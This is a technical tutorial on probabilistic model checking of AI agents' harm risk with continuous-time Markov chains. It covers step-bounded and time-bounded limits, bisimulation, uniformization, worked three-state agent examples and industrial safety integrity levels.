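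In this case the step-bounded result does change, because the human's chance of winning the race has changed. But an engineer sees the change only after re-estimating the transition probabilities at the new speed. With the old probabilities, the result would still be 0.096.

A faster agent can be less dangerous. If only recovery becomes ten times faster, both figures fall to about 0.01. *(Bi)simulation on CTMCs* (Katoen, 2009) gives a general condition under which extra speed never lowers the risk. Roughly, if one chain can match every move of another with the same probabilities and leaves each state at least as quickly, it is at least as likely to reach the target states by time t. The fourth row of the table meets this condition because the only change is that the agent spends less time in normal, which leaves the embedded chain the same.

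A step limit and a time limit can also give different verdicts when the harm threshold is zero. Harm takes at least two steps from normal, so the three-state agent satisfies "harm within one step has probability 0". It fails the same requirement for one second, because two moves can occur in a second, although the probability is only about 4 in 100 million. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state the general rule that a time-bounded until in a CTMC has a positive probability exactly when the unbounded until does, so even a very short time limit cannot reduce the probability of a possible harm to zero.

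### From a step result to a time result

Suppose an engineer has a limit on harm within K steps and needs one for t hours. If harm occurs by time t, it comes either at one of the first K steps or at a later one. In the second case the run has taken more than K steps by time t. This gives an inequality:

> P(harm by t) ≤ P(harm within K steps) + P(more than K steps by t)

The argument holds however long steps last, even if waiting times are not exponential or fast runs are more dangerous than slow ones. It requires only that harm occur at a step the engineer counts.

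There is a matching lower bound. If a run reaches harm at one of its first K steps but only after time t, then at time t it was still harmless and had taken fewer than K steps. So:

> P(harm by t) ≥ P(harm within K steps) − P(no harm and fewer than K steps by t)

For the three-state agent and t = 10 hours, K = 20 gives a poor upper bound, because the probability that the agent takes more than 20 steps in that time is over a third. With K = 34, the probability of harm within K steps is 0.157 and the probability of taking more than 34 steps in 10 hours is a little over 0.01, so the upper bound is about 0.17. With K = 8, the lower bound is 0.039 minus about 0.010, or about 0.029. The true value, 0.094, lies between the two, but the range is wide because the bounds use no assumptions about timing. The upper bound must therefore cover the case where every unusually fast run ends in harm.

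A rate limit can remove the last term of the upper bound. Suppose the software around an agent allows at most 100 tool calls in any one-hour period. The agent can then make at most 1,000 calls in 10 hours, so with K = 1,000 the probability of more than K steps is zero. Any upper bound on the probability of harm within 1,000 calls therefore also holds for 10 hours. For example, if a guardrail keeps the harm probability of each call at or below 0.00001, the probability of harm within 10 hours is at most 0.01.

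Many rate limiters reset their count at the start of each clock hour. A 10-hour period that begins at half past the hour overlaps eleven clock hours, so the agent could make 1,100 calls in it. K therefore has to be 1,100. A limit on attempted calls is also safe, since executed calls can't outnumber attempted ones.

Harm from exposure breaks the condition on counted steps, because it can happen when the agent makes no tool call. For example, an agent might turn on a stove and make no further calls, and a fire might start later that evening. The engineer would have to count the fire as a step of the environment, and a limit on the agent's calls does not limit the environment's steps.

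### Sampling the state at fixed intervals

We can also connect the two horizons by observing a CTMC only at fixed intervals Δ, such as once an hour. The observed states form a DTMC in which every step lasts exactly Δ. Its transition probabilities come from the CTMC's generator matrix Q, which has the rate from s to s′ in row s and column s′, and minus the exit rate of s on the diagonal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that the matrix exponential e^(Qt) gives the probabilities of moving between states in time t, so the DTMC's transition matrix is e^(QΔ).

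If t is a whole number k of sampling intervals, the probability of harm within k steps of the sampled chain is exactly the probability of harm within t in the CTMC. The two are equal because harm is absorbing, so harm that occurs between two observations is still present at the next one. For the three-state agent sampled hourly, one step from normal ends in harm with probability 0.0098, in risky with probability 0.0098 and in normal with probability 0.980. The probability of harm within ten steps is again 0.094. The sampled chain can go from normal to harm in one step because the CTMC can make several moves in an hour, although the CTMC itself has no direct transition from normal to harm.

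If t is not a multiple of Δ, rounding k down can only underestimate the harm and rounding it up can only overestimate it, so a cautious engineer rounds up. Periodic observations can also miss visits to states that are not absorbing. Hourly observations would miss most visits to risky, and a formula with "¬stopped" before the until could miss a halt that ended between two observations. Making the stopped states absorbing as well prevents missed halts.

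Modellers often avoid the matrix exponential by using I + QΔ, where I is the identity matrix. This approximation comes from the short-time probabilities given in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018). In a very short time Δ, the chain leaves state s with probability about E(s)Δ and moves to a particular state s′ with probability about R(s,s′)Δ. Katoen then lets Δ shrink to zero, which removes the error and gives a differential equation. If Δ stays fixed, the error remains, because the approximation ignores the chance of two or more moves in one interval.

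The result is a Markov chain only if Δ is at most the inverse of the highest exit rate, which is 36 seconds here. With one-minute intervals, the three-state agent would stay in risky with probability 1 − 100/60, which is negative.

With an interval of exactly 36 seconds, the approximation is very accurate over the long horizon, giving 0.094191 after 1,000 steps against a true value of 0.094186. Over a single interval, the true probability of harm is about 0.000037, but I + QΔ gives zero because harm needs two moves and the approximate chain can make only one. Someone checking a very small harm threshold over a short horizon could therefore certify an agent that exceeds the threshold.

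If E is the highest exit rate, the error per step is at most (EΔ)². Over t/Δ steps the errors add up to at most E²tΔ, so halving Δ halves this bound and doubles the number of steps. Using the bound to guarantee an error below 0.001 for the three-state agent over 10 hours would require a Δ of 36 microseconds and a billion steps. The bound is very cautious, as the 36-second figures show, but an engineer who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell how cautious.

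Discretization takes even more computation when a requirement limits both time and an accumulated quantity, such as the energy an agent uses. *Model Checking Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Katoen, 2010) describes a method that divides both into units of size d and ignores the possibility of more than one move in a unit of time. Its running time grows with (t/d)², where t is the time limit, so halving d makes the computation take four times as long.

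### Steps that change nothing

The number of steps also depends on how detailed a model is. Suppose an engineer splits normal into two states, reading and writing. The agent switches between them nine times an hour on average, and from either one it enters risky at the old rate of 1 per hour. The time until it enters risky has the same distribution as before, so the probability of harm within 10 hours is still 0.094. But in the embedded chain only one in ten steps from reading or writing leads to risky, so the probability of harm within 20 steps falls from 0.096 to about 0.017.

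The engineer could get an even lower 20-step figure without changing the agent. Suppose the model also includes a separate program that writes a line to a status log once a minute on average, and each line counts as a step. The 10-hour figure again stays the same, but the 20-step figure drops to about 0.003, because 60 out of 61 steps are log entries while the agent is in normal. Twenty steps now cover about 20 minutes instead of 10 hours.

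Adding a status check between tool calls, or recording planning and acting as separate steps, makes an AI agent look safer under a step-bounded requirement with the same k. The engineer can prevent this by deciding in advance what counts as a step, for example only executed calls, and keeping that definition when the model changes.

### Equivalent models and the formulas they share

Steps that leave all labels unchanged are called stuttering steps. The established theory of when they can be ignored uses bisimulation, which groups states into classes so that all states in a class behave alike. A strong bisimulation counts every move, while a weak one ignores moves within a class. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) compares these relations for DTMCs and CTMCs and matches them with formulas of PCTL and CSL.

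| Relation | States in one class must have the same labels and the same | Formulas on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| strong, DTMC | probability of moving to each class in one step | all of PCTL |
| weak, DTMC | probability of each new class, given that the state leaves its own | PCTL without "next" and without the step-bounded until |
| strong, CTMC | rate into each class | all of CSL |
| weak, CTMC | rate into each other class | CSL without "next" |

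Stuttering steps affect the "next" operator, X, in both logics because it makes a claim about the state after a single move, but they affect the until only when it is bounded by steps. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) defines the part of PCTL that corresponds to weak bisimulation, which leaves out both "next" and the step-bounded until. For CTMCs, Song, Zhang and Godskesen recall in *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that weak bisimulation corresponds to CSL with only "next" removed, so the time-bounded until stays in. Weakly bisimilar CTMCs therefore always give the same verdict on harm within t hours, but their embedded chains may give different verdicts on harm within k steps.

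In the split agent, for example, reading and writing both have a rate of 1 into risky and no other way out of their class, so each is weakly bisimilar to the original normal state. The switching rate of 9 per hour doesn't affect this because switching stays inside the class. A CTMC is also always weakly bisimilar to its uniformized version, in which slow states receive self-loops (Katoen's 2018 lectures), so the extra steps from those self-loops don't change a time-bounded result either.

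Weak bisimulation on a DTMC has one more condition, which the table leaves out. If any state in a class can eventually leave the class, every state in it must be able to. Otherwise a state that waits before moving on could share a class with an absorbing state, and an agent that will eventually cause harm would count as equivalent to one that never does.

In *Converging from branching to linear metrics on Markov chains*, Bacci, Bacci and colleagues study two distances that measure how far two chains are from being equivalent. Both use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs. The strong distance is the largest difference between the two chains in the probability of any LTL formula. The stutter distance is defined the same way, but only over formulas without "next". LTL can express "harm within 20 steps" by nesting "next" operators, so the strong distance between the embedded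 chains with and without the status log is at least 0.096 − 0.003, or about 0.09. Their stutter distance is zero. Deciding whether either distance exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Exact equivalence is too strict for agents whose speed differs slightly from the model. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) define an approximate bisimulation for CTMCs with two tolerances: ε limits how much transition probabilities may differ, and δ limits the ratio between exit rates. The paper then bounds the resulting difference in the probability of reaching a state within a given time. Separate tolerances make sense because an AI agent moved to faster hardware might still choose its actions exactly as before. If the three-state agent becomes 5 percent faster in every state, its probability of causing harm within 10 hours rises from 0.094 to 0.099, which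 is the original agent's probability for 10.5 hours.

Bisimulation also saves computation. Katoen's 2010 lectures include a model of a file-sharing protocol similar to BitTorrent with 1,048,576 states, which bisimulation groups into 792 classes. Computing a time-bounded probability on the reduced model took a tiny fraction of the original time, but finding the classes was slow, so the whole procedure was only 2.2 times as fast.

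### Several agents at different speeds

When a model contains several agents, the engineer must also decide whose moves count toward the step limit. Every agent moves once per step in a lockstep model, whereas in an asynchronous model usually only one agent moves at a time, and each move is a step of the whole system.

If two independent copies of the three-state agent run in lockstep, each makes ten visits to risky in 20 steps, and the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. If they run asynchronously, they share the 20 steps, so they complete at most ten visits between them and the probability is still about 0.096. With a limit of 10 hours instead of 20 steps, it is 1 − 0.906², or about 0.18.

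With ten agents, the lockstep and 10-hour figures both rise to about 0.63, while the asynchronous 20-step figure stays at most 0.096. A company that ran ten times as many agents would see no increase in harm under an asynchronous step limit k unless it also multiplied k by ten.

The lockstep figure is close to the 10-hour figure only because all the agents work at the same speed. Suppose instead that a human supervisor takes a minute to look at something, while an agent acts every second. In lockstep, the human gets one move for each move of the agent, so making the agent faster implicitly makes the human faster too. This is the case in the third row of the earlier table, where the step figure stays at 0.096, although the last row may be closer to reality. A modeller can fix this by making each step a fixed length of time and letting the human do nothing in most steps.

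In a CTMC, including one written for PRISM, each component has its own rates, so a faster agent more often acts before the supervisor does.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates time from action, in models without probabilities. Each transition is either a delay, which moves all agents' clocks forward by the same amount, or an action, which changes the state of one agent or of two that communicate. The example is a simplified version of Estonia's voting system, with a voter, an election authority and someone who tries to coerce the voter. The time limit in a formula applies to the sum of the delays. Adding another agent can add actions between the delays, but those actions don't count towards the limit.

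### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers of industrial safety systems have dealt with a similar choice for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, cover safety functions such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A situation that requires the valve to open is called a demand. Engineers can state the function's reliability as its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) or its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

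PFD resembles a step-bounded limit with one demand as the step, and PFH resembles a limit in real time. The standards divide both into safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest:

| Level | PFD | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

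The numbers in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they describe roughly the same frequency of accidents if there is about one demand per year. The standards also draw the line between low-demand and high-demand operation at one demand per year. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, question whether that line is reasonable and note that PFD can also be suitable for some functions with more frequent demands.

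In low-demand operation, the frequency of hazardous events is the PFD multiplied by the demand rate. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, apply this to a pressure-relief system with a fixed tolerable frequency of accidents. The safety function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) at 2 demands per year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) at 20 demands per year. The required PFH is the same in both cases.

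More demands also require more testing. A hidden fault remains until a test or demand reveals it, so a lower PFD requires shorter test intervals. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example, the operator would have to test the function 3.6 times a year at 2 demands and about 36 times a year at 20 demands. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and suggest also counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

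The two measures are not interchangeable in high-demand operation either. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, the frequency of hazardous events in this mode is at most the PFH. It can be lower because a failure does no damage if someone repairs it before the next demand. IEC 61511 permits both measures for high-demand functions, but Lundteigen and colleagues point out that it gives no guidance on choosing between them.

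The same scales apply to the three-state agent if we treat recovery as a safety function and each visit to risky as a demand. Recovery fails in one visit out of a hundred, a PFD of 0.01, which is in the SIL 1 range, just short of SIL 2. But the agent visits risky about 8,700 times in a year of continuous work, so it causes harm at a rate of about 0.0099 per hour, nearly a thousand times the highest hourly failure rate that SIL 1 allows.

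## How does uniformization turn a time limit into a sum over steps?

The 10-hour figures for the three-state agent came from two equations simple enough to solve by hand. A model with a million states has about a million such equations, which model checkers usually solve by uniformization. This method turns the CTMC into a DTMC whose steps occur at the same average rate in every state, so the number of steps in t hours follows a known distribution. The model checker computes the probability of harm within each number of steps, using the ordinary step-bounded until algorithm, and then uses that distribution to take a weighted average.

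### The algorithm for k steps

For each state s, let xₖ(s) be the probability that a path starting in s satisfies A U≤k B. Three rules determine it:

> If B holds in s, xₖ(s) = 1.<br>
> If neither A nor B holds in s, xₖ(s) = 0.<br>
> Otherwise x₀(s) = 0, and for k ≥ 1, xₖ(s) = Σ P(s,s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′).

P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and the sum runs over all states s′. Under the third rule, a path with k steps left takes one step and then has k − 1 left. States under the second rule are forbidden, because a path that enters one can no longer satisfy the formula. No state is forbidden when "true" comes before the until, but when "¬stopped" comes before it, the stopped states keep the value 0 in every round.

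A program stores one number per state. It starts with 1 in the harm states and 0 everywhere else, and applies the third rule k times. In the embedded chain of the three-state agent, the rule gives xₖ(normal) = xₖ₋₁(risky) and xₖ(risky) = 0.99 · xₖ₋₁(normal) + 0.01. The first few rounds are easy to do by hand:

| Steps k | Harm within k steps, from normal | Harm within k steps, from risky |
|---|---|---|
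| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 4 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| 20 | 0.0956 | 0.0956 |

Each round multiplies the list of values by the transition matrix. Zero entries can be skipped, so if the matrix has M non-zero entries, k rounds take about k × M multiplications. The three-state agent's matrix has four non-zero entries, so 20 steps take 80 multiplications. A model with a million states and ten transitions from each would need ten billion multiplications for a thousand steps.

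Squaring the matrix ten times gives the probabilities for 1,024 steps, but Katoen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2001), in *Faster and Symbolic CTMC Model Checking*, reject repeated squaring because it adds too many nonzero entries. The original matrix has a nonzero entry only where one transition links two states, while a high power can have one for every pair of states, or up to a trillion entries for a million states.

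### An equation with the answer inside the integral

Baier and her co-authors (2003) describe the time-bounded until with similar rules. Let F(s,t) be the probability that a run from s satisfies A U[0,t] B. It is again 1 in the B states and 0 in the forbidden ones. In any other state,

> F(s,t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σ P(s,s′) · E(s) e^(−E(s)x) · F(s′, t−x) dx

where P(s,s′) now comes from the embedded chain. The variable x is the moment of the first jump. The term E(s) e^(−E(s)x) is the probability density of a jump at that moment, P(s,s′) is the probability that the jump goes to s′, and F(s′, t−x) is the probability of success from there in the time that remains. For the three-state agent this becomes

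> F(normal,t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−x) · F(risky, t−x) dx
>
> F(risky,t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−100x) · (99 · F(normal, t−x) + 1) dx

The step-bounded rule uses only the values for k − 1. In the integral equation, the remaining time can be anything between 0 and t, so the integral contains the unknown function F at all those times. A straightforward program would choose a grid of times, store F for each state at each grid point, and approximate the integrals by sums.

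Computing the values on a time grid is slow because the points must be closer together than the shortest mean stay, which is 36 seconds for the three-state agent. With a point every 3.6 seconds, a 10-hour horizon has 10,000 points, and the value at each one depends on all the earlier points. This requires about 50 million multiplications per transition, and the result still has error from the grid.

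An early CSL algorithm solved these integral equations numerically. To save memory, it stored the model in a decision diagram, which compresses a large matrix by exploiting its regularities. The integration needed a special variant of decision diagram. Katoen and colleagues point out that the later method needs only matrix-vector multiplication, which works with the standard variant.

### Where is the chain at time t?

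The later method starts by replacing the question of whether harm occurs at some moment up to t with that of which state the chain is in at time t. Statisticians had efficient ways to answer the second question long before CSL existed. The two questions have the same answer when harm is already absorbing. For a general formula A U[0,t] B, Baier and her co-authors change the chain so that the answers match.

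The change makes every B state and every forbidden state absorbing. The probability of A U[0,t] B in the original chain then equals the probability that the changed chain is in a B state at time t.

To prove this, follow a run until it first enters one of the newly absorbing states. Until then the two chains behave identically, because they differ only in what happens after such a state. There are three cases:

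- The run enters a B state first, at some instant x no later than t. A has held at every instant before x, so the run satisfies the formula. The changed chain stays in that B state and is still there at t.
- The run enters a forbidden state first, no later than t. It has broken the condition A before reaching B, so it fails the formula. The changed chain stays in the forbidden state and is not in B at t.
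- The run enters neither by time t. It has not reached B in time, and the changed chain is not in a B state at t either.

So the changed chain is in a B state at time t exactly when the original run satisfies the formula.

This change is easy to forget when the real system can recover. Baier and her co-authors use a triple-redundant computer as their running example, in which three processors do the same calculation and a voter passes on the majority result. Each processor fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, and repairs restore one processor at a time at a rate of 1 per hour. The voter fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, which stops the whole computer. Repairing the voter takes five hours on average, and the computer then restarts with all three processors working.

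The probability that this computer goes down within three hours is 1 − e^(−0.003), or about 0.0030, because the voter fails at the same rate however many processors are working. In the unchanged chain, the probability of being down at the three-hour mark is only about 0.0023, because in about a quarter of the runs with a failure, someone has repaired the voter by then. An engineer who counts an outage as harm but skips the change would underestimate the risk by about a quarter.

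A time-bounded formula can also have forbidden states. For example, the engineer may want the probability that the computer goes down within three hours without first dropping below two working processors. The states with one or no working processor then become absorbing too. The result is only about 0.05 percent lower than before, because the computer rarely has two broken processors at once.

### One clock for every state

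We still need the probability that a CTMC is in each state at time t. The matrix exponential e^(Qt) gives these probabilities, and uniformization computes it by making steps occur at the same rate in every state.

Suppose a clock ticks at random moments at a constant rate q, which is at least as high as every exit rate in the chain. At each tick, a chain in state s makes a real move with probability E(s)/q and otherwise stays put. Real moves out of s therefore occur at rate q × E(s)/q = E(s). A real move goes to s′ with probability R(s,s′)/E(s), as in the embedded chain, so each tick takes the chain from s to s′ with probability R(s,s′)/q. This process reproduces the CTMC exactly, including its exponential waiting times.

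The DTMC that takes one step per tick is the uniformized chain. Its transition matrix is

> U = I + Q/q

where I is the identity matrix and Q the generator matrix from the previous section. The diagonal entry for s is 1 − E(s)/q, the probability of a self-loop, and it would be negative if q were lower than E(s).

For the three-state agent, the highest exit rate is 100 per hour, and q = 100 gives this chain:

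| From | to normal | to risky | to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| risky | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| harm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tick comes every 36 seconds on average. In the normal state, an average of 99 ticks out of 100 change nothing, so the agent takes 100 ticks, or one hour, to leave on average. In the risky state, every tick makes the agent leave, so the mean stay is 36 seconds. The 0.99 in the first row is the probability of staying in normal, and the 0.99 in the second row is the probability of recovery.

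Because the clock runs at the same rate everywhere, the number of ticks in t hours does not depend on which states the chain visits. It has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so the probability of exactly k ticks is e^(−qt) (qt)ᵏ/k!. Given that k ticks have occurred, the probability that the agent has reached harm is the step-bounded probability for k steps of U. Multiplying the two and adding over all k gives the formula on which CSL model checkers rely:

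> P(harm by t) = Σ Poisson(k; qt) · P(harm within k ticks of U), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on

Here Poisson(k; qt) is the probability of k ticks. Katoen and colleagues state the formula for any until A U[0,t] B, with A U≤k B on the right-hand side. The time-bounded probability is therefore a weighted average of step-bounded probabilities, and the weights depend on the time limit t and the rate q only through their product qt.

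One can also derive the formula without the clock. Since Q = q(U − I), the matrix exponential splits into two factors, e^(Qt) = e^(−qt) · e^(qtU). The split works because I commutes with every matrix. Writing the second factor as a power series gives

> e^(Qt) = Σ e^(−qt) (qt)ᵏ/k! · Uᵏ

and the k-th power of U contains the probabilities for k ticks.

The power series for e^(Qt) is also correct but useless in practice, because Q has negative numbers on its diagonal. Even for e^(−1000), the series 1 − 1,000 + 500,000 − … has terms as large as 10⁴³², which must cancel almost perfectly to leave a result near 10⁻⁴³⁴, and a computer that keeps 16 digits cannot do this. The uniformized sum avoids cancellation because every weight and every probability in it lies between 0 and 1.

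### The three-state agent over 72 seconds

With t = 0.02 hours (72 seconds), qt = 2 and the sum is short enough to do by hand. The recursion on U gives xₖ(normal) = 0.99 · xₖ₋₁(normal) + 0.01 · xₖ₋₁(risky), and xₖ(risky) is the same as in the embedded chain.

| Ticks k | Probability of k ticks | Harm within k ticks, from normal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1353 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2707 | 0 | 0 |
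| 2 | 0.2707 | 0.000100 | 0.0000271 |
| 3 | 0.1804 | 0.000199 | 0.0000359 |
| 4 | 0.0902 | 0.000298 | 0.0000269 |
| 5 | 0.0361 | 0.000397 | 0.0000143 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.000496 | 0.0000060 |
| 7 or more | 0.0045 | above 0.00059 | 0.0000028 |

The products add up to 0.000113, or 1.13 × 10⁻⁴.

If the engineer had used the average number of ticks, k = 2, the answer would have been 0.000100, which is about 12 percent too low. With a harm threshold of 0.00011, the agent would have passed when it should have failed. The figure is too low because harm takes at least two ticks. Runs with more than two ticks raise the average risk by more than runs with fewer lower it, since the risk can't fall below zero.

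Applying the same Poisson weights to the embedded chain is a worse mistake. In that chain, the probability of harm within two steps is already 0.01, and the weighted sum comes to about 0.0075. This is nearly 67 times too high because two steps of the embedded chain take about an hour on average, not 72 seconds.

Choosing different weights for the embedded chain wouldn't solve this in general, because the number of real moves in t hours depends on the route. An agent that is often in the risky state moves more often than one that stays in the normal state, and it is also more likely to do harm. The number of moves and the outcome are not independent, so we can't compute their probabilities separately and multiply them. The two chains coincide only when every state that can still move has exit rate q, because then the uniformized chain has no self-loops to add.

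### The three-state agent over ten hours

For t = 10 hours, the number of ticks has a Poisson distribution with mean qt = 1,000 and standard deviation √1,000, or about 32. About 99.8 percent of runs therefore have between 900 and 1,100 ticks, of which only about 20 are real moves. The probability of harm is about 0.085 within 900 ticks and 0.103 within 1,100. Averaging over all tick counts, weighted by their Poisson probabilities, gives 0.094186, which matches the solution of the two differential equations.

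This time the shortcut k = 1,000 works well, giving 0.094191. The probability of harm rises in nearly a straight line between 900 and 1,100 ticks, so the errors from runs with more than 1,000 ticks and runs with fewer almost cancel. The shortcut is now slightly too high because later ticks add a little less risk than earlier ones, since some runs have already ended in harm.

The shortcut is the same calculation as the previous section's 1,000 fixed 36-second intervals, because I + QΔ equals U when Δ = 1/q. The matrix gives an approximation if the ticks come exactly 36 seconds apart, but the exact answer if they come at random, 36 seconds apart on average, and the program averages over the number of ticks.

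The engineer can choose a larger q. With q = 1,000, normal has a self-loop with probability 0.999 and risky has one with probability 0.9. Over 72 seconds, the fixed-tick shortcut then uses 20 ticks and gives 0.0001116, which is about 1 percent too low instead of 12 percent. The weighted sum gives 0.000113 with either value of q, so a larger q only adds computation, and the highest exit rate is normally the best choice of q.

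The engineer should find that highest rate after making states absorbing. To calculate the probability that the three-state agent enters risky within ten hours, the engineer makes risky absorbing. The only remaining exit rate is then 1 per hour, so q can drop from 100 to 1, and the mean number of ticks falls from 1,000 to 10. The first tick takes the agent from normal to risky, so the sum is the probability of at least one tick, 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995.

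### The risk from every state at once

A program can multiply by the transition matrix forward or backward. The forward method starts with all the probability in one state and spreads it out tick by tick, which gives the probability of being in each state at time t for that starting state only. The backward method, which the step-bounded recursion also uses, starts with a 1 in each harm state and gives the probability of harm from every starting state at once.

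The version that Baier and her co-authors published in 2000 worked forward and repeated the whole calculation for each state. With N states, M transitions and a mean of qt ticks, the work grows as N × qt × M. Katoen and colleagues instead added the Poisson weights to the backward recursion of the step-bounded until. Each round multiplies the list of values by U and adds the result, times the weight for that number of ticks, to a running total. The work grows as qt × M, so the new version is up to a million times faster for a model with a million states.

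For someone who cares about only one starting state, both directions cost about the same. But a model checker needs all the states when one probability formula contains another. Consider

> P≤0.05 [ true U[0,10] P>0.015 [ true U[0,1] harm ] ]

This requires a probability of at most 0.05 that, within ten hours, the agent enters a state where the probability of harm within the next hour is above 0.015. A backward calculation for one hour gives a probability of harm of 0.0098 from normal and 0.0196 from risky, so only risky satisfies the inner formula. The probability that the agent enters risky within ten hours is the 0.99995 calculated above, which exceeds the outer formula's limit of 0.05, so the agent fails.

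A runtime monitor can use the backward version in a similar way. One calculation produces a table of the risk over the next hour from every state, and the monitor can look up the current state in it any number of times.

An exact copy of the pseudo-code in the 2001 paper can give the wrong result, because it multiplies by the matrix before adding the first term. This order is correct if the sum starts at one tick or later, as it does for large qt, where the program skips the first, negligible terms. If the sum starts at zero ticks, each weight is paired with the probability for one tick too many. For the three-state agent over 72 seconds, the result would be 0.000199 instead of 0.000113. The error can only raise the result, because the probability of harm never falls as ticks are added. It could therefore make a safe system fail a harm threshold, but could not make an unsafe one pass.

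### The triple-redundant computer

A program can't add infinitely many terms, so it stops once the remaining Poisson probability is below a tolerance. The triple-redundant computer needs very few terms. Its exit rate is highest when two processors are working. Another processor can then fail (rate 0.02), the voter can fail (0.001) or the broken processor can be repaired (1), for a total of 1.021 per hour. With q = 1.021 and t = 3 hours, qt is 3.063.

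When all three processors are working, the exit rate is only 0.031, so the self-loop has a probability of about 0.97. In every working state, the computer goes down at the next tick with probability 0.001/1.021, or about 0.00098. The probability that it goes down within k ticks is therefore 1 − 0.99902ᵏ.

For an accuracy of 10⁻⁵ (10 in a million), the sum has to run up to 13 ticks, because the probability of more than 12 ticks is about 20 in a million and the probability of more than 13 is about 4 in a million. The term for zero ticks is zero because the computer starts in a working state, so 13 terms remain. They add up to about 0.0030, which agrees with 1 − e^(−0.003).

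The three-state agent needs more than a thousand ticks for its ten hours. The difference from the computer comes from the agent's quick recovery, which sets the tick rate for the whole chain even though the agent is in risky only about 1 percent of the time. The number of states has little to do with the difference, since the computer has five and the agent three.

### Harm between two times

CSL also allows time intervals that start later than zero. The formula A U[t,t′] B requires that B holds at some instant between t and t′, and that A holds at every instant before that instant. For example, if a human closely watches an agent during its first hour, an engineer might use ¬harm U[1,10] harm to ask how likely the first harm is to occur after that hour but within ten hours of the start.

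The calculation has two phases. The first runs from 0 to t and makes absorbing only the states where A is false. The program then discards the runs that have reached one of those states and keeps the probabilities of the other states. The second phase starts from those probabilities and computes the ordinary until A U[0,t′−t] B.

After one hour, the three-state agent is in normal with probability 0.9804 and in risky with probability 0.0098, and has done harm with probability 0.0098. The probability of harm in the next nine hours is 0.0852 from normal and 0.0942 from risky. The probability that the agent does harm between hours one and ten is therefore 0.9804 × 0.0852 + 0.0098 × 0.0942, or about 0.084. Subtracting the probability of harm within one hour from the probability within ten hours gives the same result, because harm is permanent here.

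If the formula had "true" in place of "¬harm", it would also count runs in which harm occurred in the first hour, because harm is absorbing and those runs are still in the harm state at the one-hour mark. The result would be 0.094, and the later start would have no effect.

When a failure is repairable, subtraction no longer works, and the two phases need different chains. An example is the probability that the triple-redundant computer is down at some moment between hours two and three. In the first phase, repairs must continue, because an outage in the first hour may be over by the two-hour mark. The computer is down at that mark with probability 0.0016. In the second phase, the down state is absorbing, and a computer that was working at the two-hour mark goes down with probability 0.0010. The total is about 0.0026. Making the down state absorbing from the start would give 0.0030, because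 it would also count outages that ended before the two-hour mark.

### Several conditions in a row

The original CSL of Aziz and colleagues can chain more than two conditions, for example

> normal U[0,10] risky U[0,10] harm

A run satisfies this if the agent works normally until it first enters risky, then goes straight from there to harm, all within ten hours. An engineer might want the probability of such a run because the supervisors would have had no earlier near miss to warn them.

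Uniformizing the three-state agent unchanged gives the wrong answer, because the transition from risky back to normal violates the order of the conditions. A program that makes harm absorbing and checks only that the agent is in normal or risky before then would return 0.094. It would wrongly count runs that go from risky back to normal and do harm later.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose adding a marker to each state to show which condition the run has reached. A move that respects the order keeps the marker in place or advances it, and a move that breaks the order leads to an absorbing failure state. For the three-state agent, returning from risky to normal now leads to failure. The chain can only go forward, and its probability of being in harm after ten hours is almost exactly 0.01, because the agent nearly always enters risky in that time and the first visit ends in harm one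 time in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues call such a chain stratified and prove that adding the markers doesn't change the probability of the formula.

When conditions have different time limits, the program splits the calculation into phases, as it does for a limit of the form [t,t′]. Suppose the agent has to enter risky within one hour, while harm may occur up to ten hours after the start. The program uniformizes the marked chain for one hour, discards the runs still in normal, and continues with the rest for nine hours. The result is 0.01 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.0063.

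With n conditions, the marked chain has at most n times as many states and transitions as the original chain, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n. Aziz and colleagues' procedure could split a formula into as many as (n−1)ⁿ⁻¹ parts, which is 256 for five conditions and about 387 million for ten. Zhang and colleagues developed their method partly for systems biology, where researchers ask how likely a molecule's concentration is to go from high to medium to low and back again. That question takes five conditions in a row, and before their paper no efficient method could compute the probability for arbitrary time limits.

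## How does Fox-Glynn truncation work, and is its error small enough for rare harms?

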